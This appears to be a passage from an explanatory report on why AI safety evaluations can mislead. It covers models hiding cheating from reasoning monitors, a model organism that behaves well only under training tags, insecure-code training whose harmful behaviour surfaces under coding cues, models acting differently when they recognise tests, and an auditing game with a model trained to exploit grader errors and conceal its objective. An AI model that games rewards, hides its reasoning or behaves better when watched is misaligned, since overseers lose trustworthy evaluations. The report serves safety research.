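In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although it is only one comparison. The remedy is to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Developers can then still use the reasoning to detect cheating, as long as they do not also train the model to make it look clean. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

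### Learning the marks of the training setting

A model may also learn to recognise the training setting and behave well only there. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, shows how this could happen. The full paper is Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

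The researchers gave a small language model the same multiple-choice questions with one of two tags, A or B. They first trained it to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions tagged A and refused those tagged B, while Bob did the reverse. The model began each response with one of the names, and after this stage it chose each name about half the time.

If the model answers as Alice with probability w, and either character is correct with probability a on the questions it answers, then:

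accuracy on A = w × a

accuracy on B = (1 − w) × a

With w = 0.5 and a = 0.6, the model scores 30 per cent on both. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions tagged A, which rewarded Alice's correct answers but not Bob's refusals and so pushed w towards 1. At w = 1, the formulas give 60 per cent on A and zero on B, even though each character would still answer as before.

This is close to what happened. In the main experiment, averaged over five seeds, accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The starting score was above 30 per cent because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer. When they drew answers at random in a preliminary check, accuracy on A rose from 30 to 60 per cent. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were identical under both tags, so lack of knowledge can't explain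 the model's failure on the other tag.

A held-out test with new questions tagged A would have shown only improvement. Changing the tag reveals the problem, but retraining on the failed cases may not solve it. In another version, the researchers marked questions with the years 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 improved the answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 did not improve the answers for 2027. The robot company could face the same problem if it retrained its robot for each new building and the robot learned only which buildings counted.

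Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately taught the model these habits, so their experiment shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without teaching a model to respond to a tag. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that training on such code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

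When up to 90 per cent of the training mixture was flawed code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. The researchers then added an instruction to format each answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming. With only 20 per cent flawed code in the mixture, the rates were 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1.

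When Dubiński and colleagues first trained models on flawed code alone and then on as many as 10,000 helpful examples, some harmful behaviour also remained in response to prompts with coding cues. Their results support repeating safety tests with features of the training data added to the prompts. To do this, developers would need to know which training data might be harmful, or try many kinds of prompt.

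### Noticing the test

Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use, and reports of models reasoning about whether they are being tested and what a grader would reward. Such studies may measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, whether it raises the possibility unprompted, or whether it behaves differently as a result. The score is misleading only if the model behaves differently, and a model can recognise a test without doing so.

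Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test cases, the measured rate is 2 per cent. If the cases were more realistic and it recognised only half of them, the measured rate would rise to 5 per cent, although the model had not changed. A tester who knew the share of recognised cases could correct for it, but counting only the cases where the model mentions a test may miss many of them. Google's accidental penalty shows that a model's reasoning can become less revealing while its behaviour gets worse.

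A crossed test can measure the effect directly by keeping the task the same and changing only the signs that it is a test. Kutasov and colleagues made a comparable change by renaming the AI in a fictional dilemma about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when that AI was called Claude than when it had another name. A test that always used the name Claude would therefore have understated how often the model could misbehave in another role.

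Realistic material makes a test harder to recognise, and a separate team can keep the test's details from the people who train the model. Anthropic tried this separation in a blind auditing game. One team trained a model to exploit 47 known errors in the program that scored its answers, and left another 5 errors out of the training to test whether it would exploit those too. The team also trained the model not to admit why it behaved this way. Auditing teams then had to uncover the model's hidden objective. Because the first team knew the objective, the game could test the auditors as well as the model.
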